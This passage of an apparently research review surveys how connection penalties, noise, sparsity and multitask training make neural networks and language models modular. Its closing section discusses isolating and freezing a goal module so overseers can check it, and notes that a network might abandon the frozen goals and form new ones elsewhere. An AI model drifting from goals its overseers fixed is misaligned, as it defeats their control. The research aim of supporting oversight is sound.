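where d is the straight-line distance between the two neurons. This distance is 1 for neurons directly opposite each other in adjacent layers and about 1.41 for neurons at opposite ends. After subtracting 0.95, the longest connection counts about nine times as much as the shortest. When Soligo and colleagues subtracted 1 instead, the shortest connections became free. The resulting modules were well isolated, but they matched the patterns of activity in the network poorly.

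The logarithm penalizes one large weight less than several small ones with the same total. Under L1, two weights of 1 incur the same penalty as one weight of 2. Under the logarithmic penalty, for the longest connections, the two weights together incur a penalty of about 0.76, and the single weight about 0.66. In a direct comparison, the logarithm gave more isolated modules than L1 for the same reward.

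The penalty was off for the first 20% of training, rose steadily until 30%, and then stayed constant, so the agent had learned something useful before the penalty began. Neurons swapped positions throughout, much as in Liu and colleagues' method. After 4 million frames of experience, the team deleted all weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer. They then trained the network for another 2 million frames without the penalty, which recovered some of the lost reward. The deleted weights stayed at zero, so the modules couldn't reconnect. This seems a sensible way to preserve modules, which tend to disappear once the pressure stops.

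As the penalty increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. In the three-dimensional environment, for example, one module took in the x-coordinates of objects and controlled left and right movement, another did the same for up and down, and a third for forward and backward. Inputs and outputs could also change places, so the starting layout did not determine this result. In the key environment, both modules still used the input that indicates which key is correct, because the agent can't do the task without it.

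To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started with a standard algorithm that searches for the division with the highest Q. It often split a module between layers, because Q compares the network with random networks in which any two units can connect. The layers of a neural network connect only to adjacent layers, so even a real module looks loosely connected by comparison. The team therefore merged the pieces whenever this improved the sum of two other scores. These were isolation, which is the share of a module's total weight that stays inside it, and how well the modules matched groups of neurons with correlated activity.

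They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Length weighting and swapping both increased isolation, but less when the penalty was strong, probably because a very sparse network has isolated paths anyway. Only length weighting improved the agreement with correlated activity.

#### Testing what the modules do

Interventions give stronger evidence about a module's function than correlated activity does. In three example networks, Soligo and colleagues tried to disable one module at a time by setting all its weights to −50. In a three-dimensional network, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a key network, disabling another reduced up and down moves by 95%. A key network trained with a sixth of the penalty separated less cleanly, with reductions of 91% for one axis and 42% for the other. In the obstacle environments, the agents succeeded less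 often, but the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules apparently still made reasonable decisions.

Reversing the sign of every weight in a module did more damage than disabling the module, because the agent then moved the wrong way along the module's axis instead of avoiding it. In the three-dimensional network, reversal reduced the average reward by 73%, compared with 36% for disabling. These results show that the modules had different functions, although an overseer would not usually ask for a split by direction of movement.

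#### The cost in reward

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the average reward fell by 11.4% in the flat obstacle environment, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key environment. Training took 17% longer. The final networks had about 90% to 97% fewer weights than networks trained without the penalty, so they would take less computation to run.

The obstacle networks lost reward because, as the penalty grew, they relied more on the position of the goal and less on the positions of the obstacles. With a strong enough penalty, they ignored the obstacles completely. Some of their apparent tidiness therefore came from dropping crash avoidance, the part of the task that was hardest to fit into a sparse network. A loss isn't inevitable, since Clune and colleagues found that a connection cost improved performance on the retina task. But a developer would need to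 check which abilities a penalty removes as well as the average score.

Sparse wiring was useful even in the video game Pong, where the agent moves along a single axis and its network formed only one module. The wiring showed that the agent relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. This worked in training because that opponent always followed the ball, but it would fail against an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained the agent, which performed only slightly worse.

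### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues got modules without giving neurons positions at all. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. It had three hidden layers of 32 units. During training, they added random noise to the activity h of each unit, with variance

σ² |h|^α

If α is 0, the noise is additive, meaning that its size does not depend on the unit's activity. If α is 1, the variance is proportional to activity, roughly as in real neurons. If α is 2, the typical size of the noise is proportional to activity.

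With additive noise, the network solved the task but mixed the four signals. With α equal to 1 or 2, it formed four groups of units, each connected to one input. A linear network did not form modules under the same noise with α = 2.

The reason is visible in the error that the noise causes. The next layer multiplies the noise by its weights, so the expected extra squared error is

σ² Σ w² |h|^α

where w is the weight of a connection and h is the activity of the unit that sends the signal. If α is 0, the activity drops out and what remains is weight decay, which can't distinguish the separated copying network from its rotations. If α is 2, the cost depends on the product of squared weights and squared activity. In a linear copying network this is no help either, since the separated and rotated versions both have an average cost of 2σ² when the inputs are uncorrelated with a variance of 1.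 With nonlinear units, mixing is no longer free. This is probably related to Dorrell and colleagues' finding that a unit carrying a mixture may need higher activity to avoid losing information.

Qian and colleagues then dropped the noise and used the formula itself as a penalty, summing w²h² over all connections, and modules formed again. Penalizing only the activity also produced modules but left many units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because an active unit with weak outgoing connections adds almost nothing to the penalty, so it can become useful later. Weight decay alone produced no modules. The combined penalty worked less well with units whose output levels off for large inputs.

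Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, had a similar effect to noise with α = 2. Switching off a unit of activity h with probability p creates an error whose mean square is ph², which also grows with the square of the activity. Developers who use dropout may therefore already be mildly encouraging modules, although the experiment tested this only in a very small network.

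The penalty still allowed mixing where the task required it. When two of the inputs had to be combined before the nonlinear functions, the network combined them in the first layer and kept four separate paths afterwards. When the mixing came at the end, it kept the paths separate until the last layer. The wiring changed with the task as one would predict, which makes the result more convincing than a rise in Q would.

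#### Accuracy and data

Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate, at least when they were small. The noise level in the main experiments, σ = 0.1, was near the point where the two effects balanced. The penalty was partly meant to produce modules without the slow learning and lost accuracy that come with noise. When noise was added after training, networks trained with the penalty were more accurate than those trained with weight decay, but only if they had enough training data to become modular.

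The amount of data is the bigger obstacle. The number of examples needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of separate functions, D. To keep input 2 out of the calculation of output 1, the network has to learn that changing input 2 makes no difference to it. Qian and colleagues argue that this takes somewhat more than D examples close enough together for the functions to look like straight lines. If such a neighborhood has width Δ and each input has a range of L, only a share (Δ/L)^D of the data falls inside it. The total number of examples is therefore about

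N ≈ βD (L/Δ)^D

where β is a constant greater than 1. Suppose the range of each input is three neighborhoods wide. Four functions then require about 324β examples, and eight require about 52,000β.

The argument applies to any learner that starts out open to every possible function, so a better penalty of the same kind wouldn't avoid it. It may be too pessimistic for real data, where the functions are not arbitrary and a network can often learn about one part of a task while another stays fixed. But it suggests that a penalty can't make up for a lack of data showing which parts of a task are independent. Qian and colleagues built networks with separate paths from the start, and these needed much less data to generalize to unfamiliar combinations of inputs.

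### Several tasks in one network

Soligo's agents and Qian's networks had tasks that separate almost completely, whereas *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) studied tasks that overlap. The network received two seven-bit strings, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at the same time. It had three hidden layers of 300 units and a separate set of outputs for each task. Training penalized |w|^γ for each weight w, with γ = 1 (L1) in most experiments, regardless of the connection's length.

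To find the part of the network that does a given task, the team set one weight at a time to zero and measured how much that task's outputs changed. In each layer, they selected the quarter of the weights with the largest effects, or fewer if the rest had almost no effect. Then they set all the other weights to zero at once, including those leading to the outputs. If the selected weights do the task on their own, the network should stay accurate on that task and become less accurate on the others.

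In 30 separately trained networks, the selected weights preserved their tasks only partly when there was no penalty. A mild penalty made them considerably more accurate but didn't make the selection smaller. A penalty five times as strong made the selection much smaller and kept accuracy close to that of the whole network. The team found similar selectivity with logical operations, with pairs of handwritten digits and in a tiny transformer.

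However, the selected parts were far from exclusive to their tasks. In one set of experiments, Shi and colleagues gave a single task five times its normal weight in training. When that task was ab or a(a + b), the selected parts were more accurate on their own task than on the others by 0.16 to 0.19 of the whole network's accuracy. When it was a² or b², the difference was considerably smaller, so prioritizing a task did not reliably give it a more separate part. Accuracy was the share of bits that were right, so even guessing would score well above zero, which limits how large the difference can be. Much of the computation still seems to have been shared.

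#### Specialization near the output

Shi and colleagues also scored how far the important weights in each layer served one task instead of several. After 5,000 passes through the data, the median score for the deepest hidden layer was 0.28 with no penalty and 0.48 with a mild one. With a penalty five times as strong, the score rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes to 0.88 after 5,000. Doubling that penalty gave 0.73 and 0.87 at the same two points, so specialization came sooner but ended at about the same level. The middle layer reached intermediate scores, and the first layer remained mostly shared throughout.

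This pattern has a fairly simple explanation. All five tasks read the same bits, so sharing the early steps is efficient. The deepest hidden layer feeds five separate sets of outputs, and the penalty on connections to those outputs is higher when a unit serves more than one set. The high scores in that layer may therefore depend partly on the researchers giving each task its own outputs. A language model uses the same outputs for everything, so we shouldn't expect the same pattern there without further evidence.

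Penalties with γ = 1 and γ = 0.5 both gave small, specialized parts. A squared penalty of the same nominal strength worked much less well, leaving larger parts that preserved their tasks less accurately and deeper layers that were less specialized. This agrees with the rotation example and with Qian and colleagues' results for weight decay.

In the most impressive test, the team reused the parts to compute a(a + b), which equals a² + ab. They passed the output of the addition part, together with a, to the multiplication part. They also ran the squaring and multiplication parts side by side and added the results. Both methods worked without retraining, and with the two strongest penalties they were at least as accurate as the original network. The parts did not connect directly, because the researchers had to convert each output into clean bits before passing it on. Still, the test is good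 evidence that each part had learned a recognizable operation, which a selectivity score alone would not establish.

### Language models with almost no connections

The largest experiments come from OpenAI and do not use geometry. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This method limits the number of connections instead of penalizing them, so the developer chooses the number in advance.

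Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, while freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

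The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections, where nodes include neurons and the channels that carry information between layers. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the type to the end of the string. The team also traced how a model tracks nested lists. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

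These small circuits are not necessarily modules, which should have few connections to the outside. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283. These components therefore seem to take part in much else. Gao and colleagues also found that in more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other functions. The experiment shows that sparse wiring can confine a narrow skill to a few units, but not that a model divides into a manageable number of parts, since the team neither measured Q nor looked for larger groups.

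#### What sparse models cost

For a fixed total size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect better methods to reduce the computation needed but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They aim to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and look for patterns that larger models share.

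They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with added layers that translate between the two models' activity. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translating the change back made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. If this approach scaled, developers could study a capable model without making it sparse, but the evidence so far is limited to two hand-picked examples.

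Later work has made more of the sparse models understandable without making them much larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, interpretability is still difficult to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training sparse models still takes much more computation than training ordinary ones.

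Limiting activity instead of connections may take fewer resources. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at a time. The model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model to predict text equally well. Its neurons were much easier to describe in words, and in 14 of 15 test sentences a small circuit (median 12 neurons) reproduced the model's prediction almost fully. But each circuit explains only one prediction, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether the neurons form larger groups with separate functions.

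## Networks trained by gradient descent on changing or multiple tasks

Several groups have added wiring penalties to gradient descent, but hardly anyone has used it with changing goals. The most direct test is a small experiment that a reader of the AI Safety Camp team's posts ran and described in a comment.

### Pairs of digits and a changing formula

The commenter followed the team's proposal for a digit task with random goals that never repeat. In the fixed condition, the network must output the sum of two digits, x + y, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). In the varying condition, it must output ax + by, where a and b are nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that the program redraws every 10 epochs. For the last 10 epochs, a and b are both 1, so both conditions end on the same task. Goals can still repeat, but with 256 possible pairs and nine random draws, this happens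 in only about one run in eight.

Instead of calculating Q, the commenter measured how much the network's activity changes when one digit changes and the other stays the same. If v and w are the lists of activities for two such images, the score is

|v − w| / √(|v| |w|)

In a network with a separate part for each digit, changing the right digit doesn't affect the activity of the part for the left digit, so the score should be fairly low. Over about four runs each, it averaged 0.68 with the fixed goal (spread about 0.02) and 0.55 with changing goals (spread about 0.05). The average for changing goals excludes one or two runs in which the network failed to learn anything.

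A drop of about a fifth is probably more than noise, but it's hard to interpret. Like weight decay, the score is the same for a separated layer and any rotation of it, because a rotation changes neither the lengths of v and w nor the distance between them. The score can also fall for reasons unrelated to separate parts. Adding the same amount to every unit's activity leaves |v − w| unchanged but makes |v| and |w| larger if the activities are positive. The targets ranged from −144 to 144 in the varying condition and from 0 to 18 in the fixed one, which could easily have changed the typical level of activity. The commenter wasn't satisfied with the measure either. The AI Safety Camp team had run into a similar problem, in that two of its candidate measures could give conflicting results on whether the same network was modular.

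Another, simpler explanation for the drop is that the network with changing goals had to preserve more information, whether or not the change over time mattered. A network that outputs x + y only needs to carry the sum to its last layer, but one that has to keep up with changing values of a and b must keep both digits recoverable, or learn to read the images again after every change. A useful control would be a network that outputs both x + y and x − y from the start. If it also scored 0.55, the drop wouldn't require a changing goal. The commenter didn't run this control or an ablation.

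*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* applies changing goals to a harder problem, image recognition. (Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one.) The paper trains networks either on a goal that switches between recognizing birds and recognizing dogs or on birds alone. The networks then learn to recognize cats and ships, and the paper measures their accuracy and how closely their filters, the small sets of weights that detect visual patterns, still resemble the earlier ones. Neither measure shows whether different parts of a network do separate jobs. It is also unclear which subproblems the bird and dog tasks share, whereas the digit task has an obvious split.

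Much of the work on learning tasks in sequence doesn't address where modules come from, because the researchers build them in. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026), for example, compares a single recurrent network with one that sends each of two tasks' inputs to its own module. This can show whether modules are useful but not whether training would create them. *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks* (Gu, Mattar and colleagues, 2023) does study how modules form and change, but in networks that continually judge whether a stimulus is familiar, so the stimuli change while the goal stays the same.

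### Changing goals and many tasks at once

Under gradient descent, switching quickly between two goals is nearly the same as training on both together. Suppose the steps alternate between reducing an error L₁ and reducing an error L₂. Two steps together change the weights by

−η × (slope of L₁ + slope of L₂)

apart from a correction proportional to η², which is negligible when the step size η is small.

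If no single network can meet both goals, the result is a compromise. On the retina task, AND and OR have different correct answers for images with an object on only one side, and a network that minimizes the squared error over both goals will output a value halfway between "true" and "false" for those images. In the digit experiment, a and b average 0, so very fast changes would train the network to output 0 for every image. To avoid this, either the goal must stay the same long enough for the network to adapt, or an extra input must indicate which goal applies.

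When an extra input specifies the current goal, the changing goals become parts of one larger task. Researchers call this multitask learning, and most of the evidence from trained networks is about it. A network whose input includes "AND" or "OR" can learn both tasks and doesn't have to relearn either when the goal changes. It therefore gains nothing from being easy to change, the proposed reason changing goals favor modules. If modules appear anyway, something else must favor them, perhaps interference between tasks, as in Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks.

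### Many tasks in one recurrent network

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on the 20 laboratory-style tasks that later studies of spatial layout also used. An input indicated the current task, and training mixed the tasks at random. In many networks, the units formed groups, each active in a subset of the tasks, and disabling a group mainly harmed performance on those tasks.

The number of groups that units formed depended heavily on the activation function. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different settings. Among those that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of the networks whose units can respond without limit formed more than five groups. About 80% of those whose units level off formed two, the lowest number the method could report. L1 penalties on weights or activity made much less difference. Saha and colleagues later showed that a network without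 specialized units can still keep two tasks in separate subspaces, so a lack of groups doesn't mean that the tasks were inseparable.

The groups often matched an operation shared by several tasks instead of a whole task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found that multitask networks learn patterns of activity for subtasks such as memory and categorization, and that tasks with a subtask in common often reuse the same pattern. The hypothesis of modularly varying goals predicts this kind of reuse, but here the goals didn't have to change over time.

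In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained networks of several sizes on different numbers of the same tasks and calculated Q from the absolute values of the recurrent weights. In networks with 64 or 32 units, Q had no apparent relationship to the number of tasks. In networks with 25 or 16 units, which had difficulty learning the tasks, Q was higher with more tasks.

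Wu and Gu suggest that modules let a small network reuse scarce units. They may be right, but the effect appeared only in networks that performed poorly, and they reported neither a normalized score nor an ablation. A network that fails at some of its tasks could have a high Q without having a working part for each task. The result also gives little reason to expect that adding tasks would make a network modular if it has ample capacity for them. It's unclear whether large language models have that much capacity, since they have billions of parameters but also a vast range of things to learn.

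*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* compares training regimes more directly. Recurrent networks that learned many tasks simultaneously were more modular than networks that learned one, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that learned the tasks incrementally were the most modular, and they continued to perform well after the researchers selectively removed connections. This is the best evidence so far that, under gradient descent, changing the tasks over time increases modularity beyond the effect of having many tasks. However, incremental learning introduces new tasks, whereas modularly varying goals recombine the same subproblems, so the two might increase modularity for different reasons.

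Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that units were less specialized for two closely related tasks when they trained the tasks in sequence, using a technique that protects weights important for earlier tasks, than when they trained all the tasks together. This doesn't strictly conflict with the finding above, because that finding is about the modularity of the network and this one is about the activity of single units. Protecting old weights also forces the network to fit new tasks around them. But the result does show that learning in sequence doesn't reliably give each task its own units.

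#### Growing the connections

Wu and Gu also varied when the connections appeared. One set of networks started with 84 units and no recurrent connections, then gained 10 connections every 500 training batches until it had 800. Another set had all 800 from the start. The growing networks were more modular than the second set whether the program placed connections at random, favored short connections (using distances from a map of the human cortex), or mixed the two rules.

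The result for random placement is odd, because the task had no influence on which units became connected. The two sets should have had similar wiring diagrams on average, so the difference in Q presumably came from the sizes of the weights. Perhaps the first connections trained for about 40,000 batches and the last for only a few hundred, which would leave the growing networks with a few strong connections and many weak ones. In calculating Q, such a network resembles a sparser one, and sparser networks tend to score higher. Comparing each network with a copy whose weights are shuffled among its connections would test this.

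### Learning rules that leave the other parts alone

Changing goals can favor a modular network only if learning changes the right module and mostly leaves the others alone. A mutation often alters just one connection, but gradient descent moves every weight at once. Suppose a network has correctly read the digits 3 and 5 and adds them with weights of 1, giving 8. If the goal changes to 2x + 3y, the right answer is 21. The slope of the squared error with respect to the network's estimate of the first digit is

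2 × (8 − 21) × 1 = −26

so gradient descent pushes this estimate above 3, even though 3 was right. Only the two output weights needed to change, but the part that reads digits changes too.

*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) examines which learning rules avoid this problem for agents that learn from rewards. Suppose an agent has learned to take actions A, B and C in that order, and the task changes so that D should replace C. Ideally, only the last decision would change. Chang and colleagues treat the agent as a set of functions, one per action, each of which scores how good its action is in the current situation. They call a learning rule modular if the corrections to different decisions are independent, given the current functions and what happened in the episode.

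They prove that policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, never meet this condition. The probabilities must add up to 1, so making C less likely makes other actions more likely. Methods that add up rewards over several later steps also fail, because they use the same sum to correct several decisions. If the final step goes wrong, the agent is also penalized for A and B.

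The rules that can pass are single-step temporal-difference methods. They correct the score of the chosen action by

reward + best score in the next situation − current score

When C fails, C's score falls. The failure does not directly affect A and B, because their corrections depend on the scores in the situations they lead to. The proof requires that no two steps in an episode lead to the same situation. The functions themselves are independent only if they also share no weights.

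Chang and colleagues compared a modular algorithm that meets both conditions with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and with a version of PPO that has a separate network for each action. The modular algorithm consistently adapted fastest across nine changes that each required replacing one decision. When the last of three decisions had to change, it adapted 13.9 times as efficiently as PPO, although the two had learned the original task about equally fast. PPO with separate networks was slower than the modular algorithm, apparently because it unlearned the first two decisions and had to relearn them.

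A second experiment pointed to a different cause. The agents learned one task, then another that used different actions, and then returned to the first. The modular algorithm recovered more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but PPO with separate networks did about as well. Separate weights seem to have been enough to prevent forgetting in this case, whatever the learning rule.

These tasks involved only two or three decisions, and the researchers built in the separate functions. Chang and colleagues also point out that the independence holds only for a single update, and the functions come to depend on each other over many updates. Still, the work suggests one reason changing goals might favor modules less in trained networks than in evolved ones. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, and all of a language model's decisions share the same weights, so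 such training meets neither condition.

### Neurons for languages but not for subjects

Pretrained language models offer a natural experiment on the effect of many tasks without a deliberate cost on connections. Their training text mixes languages, subjects and kinds of reasoning. The goal doesn't really change over time, because the text is mixed throughout training and usually indicates what kind of prediction is needed.

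Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for specialized neurons in three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used two sets of domains. One consisted of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The other consisted of four academic subjects: quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. For every neuron, they calculated the share of its activity that belongs to each domain,

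share = average activity in the domain / sum of its average activities in all four

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for every domain. A neuron counted as strongly selective if its highest share was above 0.60, which means it was more than 4.5 times as active in that domain as in the other three on average.

None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed this threshold for a subject, while between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons passed it for languages and code. Yet a simple linear classifier could identify a question's subject from the model's activity more than 85% of the time. The models therefore represent the subject, but not through neurons that are active mainly for it.

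Armstrong and colleagues then set the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain to zero, and compared the damage with that from disabling the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, they measured how much worse the model predicted text. Averaged over the four domains, the error in the domain whose neurons were disabled rose by 1.82 nats in the smallest model and 3.37 in the largest, meaning the model gave the correct next piece of text about 6 and 29 times less probability. The error in the other domains barely changed. In the largest model, disabling just 0.5% of the neurons raised the error on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

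The evidence about subjects is less clear. Disabling a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and on the other subjects by 3 to 8 points. The paper calls this pattern flat and gives 2.4 as the highest ratio between the two losses. That ratio is inconsistent with the averages, because the model that lost 3 points on other subjects lost at least 12 on the subject itself, a ratio of about 4 or more. The individual results were irregular, and disabling the elementary-science neurons harmed every subject. Still, there seems to be some selectivity, though far less than for languages.

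The measure of selectivity also makes subject-specific neurons hard to find. For example, a neuron might have an activity of 10 on biological terms and 0.5 on everything else. If one word in ten in a biology question is such a term, the neuron's average activity is 1.45 in biology and 0.5 in each other subject. Its share for biology is 0.49, so it fails the test despite responding 20 times as strongly to biological terms. A neuron for Chinese doesn't have this problem, because it can respond to nearly every word in a Chinese text.

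The neurons specialized for Spanish and Chinese were concentrated in the last layers, where a model determines its next output. Some of them may mainly help produce the right words or characters, so specialization for a language doesn't necessarily mean the model has a separate system for thinking in it.

Disabling the neurons for code also lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems written in English, by 16 to 24 points more than disabling random neurons did. These figures are imprecise because the test had only 150 problems, but the effect was large in all three models. Disabling the neurons for Spanish had little or no effect on math. Disabling those for Chinese had little effect in two models but lowered accuracy by 10 points in the third. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this difference to how much Chinese mathematics was in each model's training data, but they assumed those amounts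 instead of measuring them.

### Neurons for kinds of reasoning

Han and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about English-language abilities. Their 46 tasks comprised 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic and code. For each pair of slightly different problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, they estimated a neuron's importance as

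(activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × slope

where the slope is how strongly the neuron's activity affects the model's preference between the two answers. Anything that stays the same in both problems, such as the general topic, mostly drops out of this calculation.

Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Both figures are well above the overlap expected by chance, which is at most about 0.1% when each task has 0.1% of the neurons. A program that grouped the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains. But tasks from different domains still share some important neurons, and even within a domain most of them differ from task to task. The domains therefore look more like families of overlapping circuits than four compact modules.

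The ablation results vary a lot by domain.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall within-domain average of 25.9% mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 task pairs. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average to about 19%. The evidence for a separate set of neurons is weakest for social reasoning, since disabling the neurons for one social task leaves performance on the others mostly intact.

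The domains might separate just because their texts use different words. To check this, Han and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks. The method separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This is some evidence that vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result. But the method depends on a model's preference between a right and a wrong answer, so it can't be expected to find much in a model that can't do the task. Han and colleagues also controlled directly for similarity in meaning and still found a relationship between shared computations and shared neurons, which is probably more convincing evidence.

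### Why the two studies differ

The studies are less contradictory than they appear, partly because they divide up abilities differently. Answering biology and history questions can both involve recalling a fact and comparing it with the options, whereas adding numbers involves different operations from inferring someone's feelings. If networks specialize by operation, as Yang's and Driscoll's recurrent networks often did, we should expect to find neurons specialized for arithmetic but not for biology. Armstrong and colleagues' finding of a link between code and math also fits, since Han and colleagues classify both as formal reasoning.

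The way each group chose neurons probably also matters. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that are much more active in one domain, while Han and colleagues looked for neurons that affect the answer. A neuron could be active in every domain but affect the answer only in some. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on slopes might find neurons that theirs missed. Other differences in procedure seem less important. Han and colleagues replaced neurons' activity instead of setting it to zero, but got similar results when they tried zero. They also found the same pattern of overlap when they selected anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of neurons.

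Model size could also explain the disagreement, because the smallest model in Han's study has more than three times as many parameters as the largest in Armstrong's. Armstrong and colleagues found that disabling language neurons did more damage in larger models, but their three models came from three different developers, so other differences could account for the trend. Both studies included Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion parameters in Armstrong's and 32 and 72 billion in Han's. Testing Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with both methods on both sets of domains would show how much of the disagreement comes from size.

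Armstrong and colleagues showed that academic subjects don't separate neuron by neuron, but they might separate as weighted combinations of neurons, which neither study tested. Saha and colleagues looked for a division between grammar and meaning in small language models. Their grammar score measured how much better the part intended for grammar was than the part intended for meaning at finding sentences with the same structure. Their meaning score measured the reverse for sentences with the same meaning. In one model, dividing up individual neurons gave scores of 0.33 for grammar and 0.16 for meaning, while dividing up weighted combinations of neurons gave 0.94 and 0.66. This test measured what the combinations represent without ablating them, so it doesn't establish that one can remove grammar and spare meaning. But a linear classifier also uses weighted combinations, and its success on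 academic subjects makes them a natural place to look for separable subjects.

The two groups also explain specialization differently. Armstrong and colleagues argue that dedicated neurons form only where the training text falls into groups with different words and symbols. Training on Chinese text then repeatedly adjusts one set of neurons and leaves those for English largely unchanged, whereas training on biology and physics texts adjusts the same neurons because the texts share most of their words. Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons prevent different computations from interfering with each other, both when a model uses them together and when it learns them.

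Han's results count against the strict version of Armstrong's explanation, because physical and social reasoning tasks both use ordinary English but still rely on partly separate neurons. A weaker version, in which differences in wording strengthen specialization, fits both studies. But neither group manipulated the training data, so neither can show that its explanation is the cause. Methods that assign domains to chosen parameters intervene in training, but they impose a division and so don't test whether the data would create one.

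One could test Armstrong's explanation directly by training two small models on the same texts. In one model, each word in the biology texts would get its own symbol, which the other texts don't use, so the models would differ only in how much vocabulary the texts share. If neurons for biology appeared only in the model with separate symbols, the explanation would have much stronger support. The interference explanation is harder to test, because one would have to vary how much two computations conflict while keeping their vocabulary and frequency the same. The retina task and its relatives allow this control, but in ordinary text it is difficult even to say which computations conflict.

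## Whether induced modules fall where an overseer needs them

None of the experiments so far tried to separate a network's goal from its knowledge, though this may be the boundary an overseer would most want. The AI Safety Camp team and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who advised the team, have suggested that the right kind of training might produce this separation.

### Why a goal might become a module

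The suggestion extends the hypothesis of modularly varying goals. Suppose an agent has to navigate a small two-dimensional world, and its objective keeps changing while the same navigation skills stay useful. An agent that stores its objective in one place can adapt by changing that place, while one that has mixed the objective with its knowledge of the world has to relearn some of both. The team wondered whether such training, perhaps with a connection cost added, would lead to an explicit part of the network that holds the current objective. They also considered keeping the goal fixed and varying what it takes to reach it. They called the idea vague, and it rests partly on the impression that people can think about what they want separately from what is true.

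The team also sketched how an overseer might use such a part. Developers would find the part that holds a system's goals while the system is still weak and fairly easy to understand, freeze those weights, and only then train the rest to become more capable. The team highly doubted that this would work as stated. The growing network might stop using the frozen part and form new goals elsewhere, so training would have to keep favoring the original goals.

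People can check a goal module only if they understand what is in it. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that they could. It holds that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a small amount of summary information, because noise wipes out the rest. It also holds that a wide range of minds will learn the same summaries as concepts. In a tank of gas, for example, the path of a single molecule doesn't affect anyone standing nearby, but the temperature and pressure do. If the hypothesis is right, both people and neural networks should learn concepts like temperature.

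In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth separates abstraction, which is mostly about the structure of the world, from modularity, which is about the structure of a system under selection. The claim that selection makes a system's modules reflect the world's abstractions is therefore a substantive one. Wentworth is a leading proponent of this claim, but he thinks it has not yet been properly stated, because researchers don't have the right language for modularity. He considers scores computed on a graph, such as Q, "hacky" stand-ins for a measure of how information flows between parts, and thinks theorems about them would need strong assumptions and prove little.

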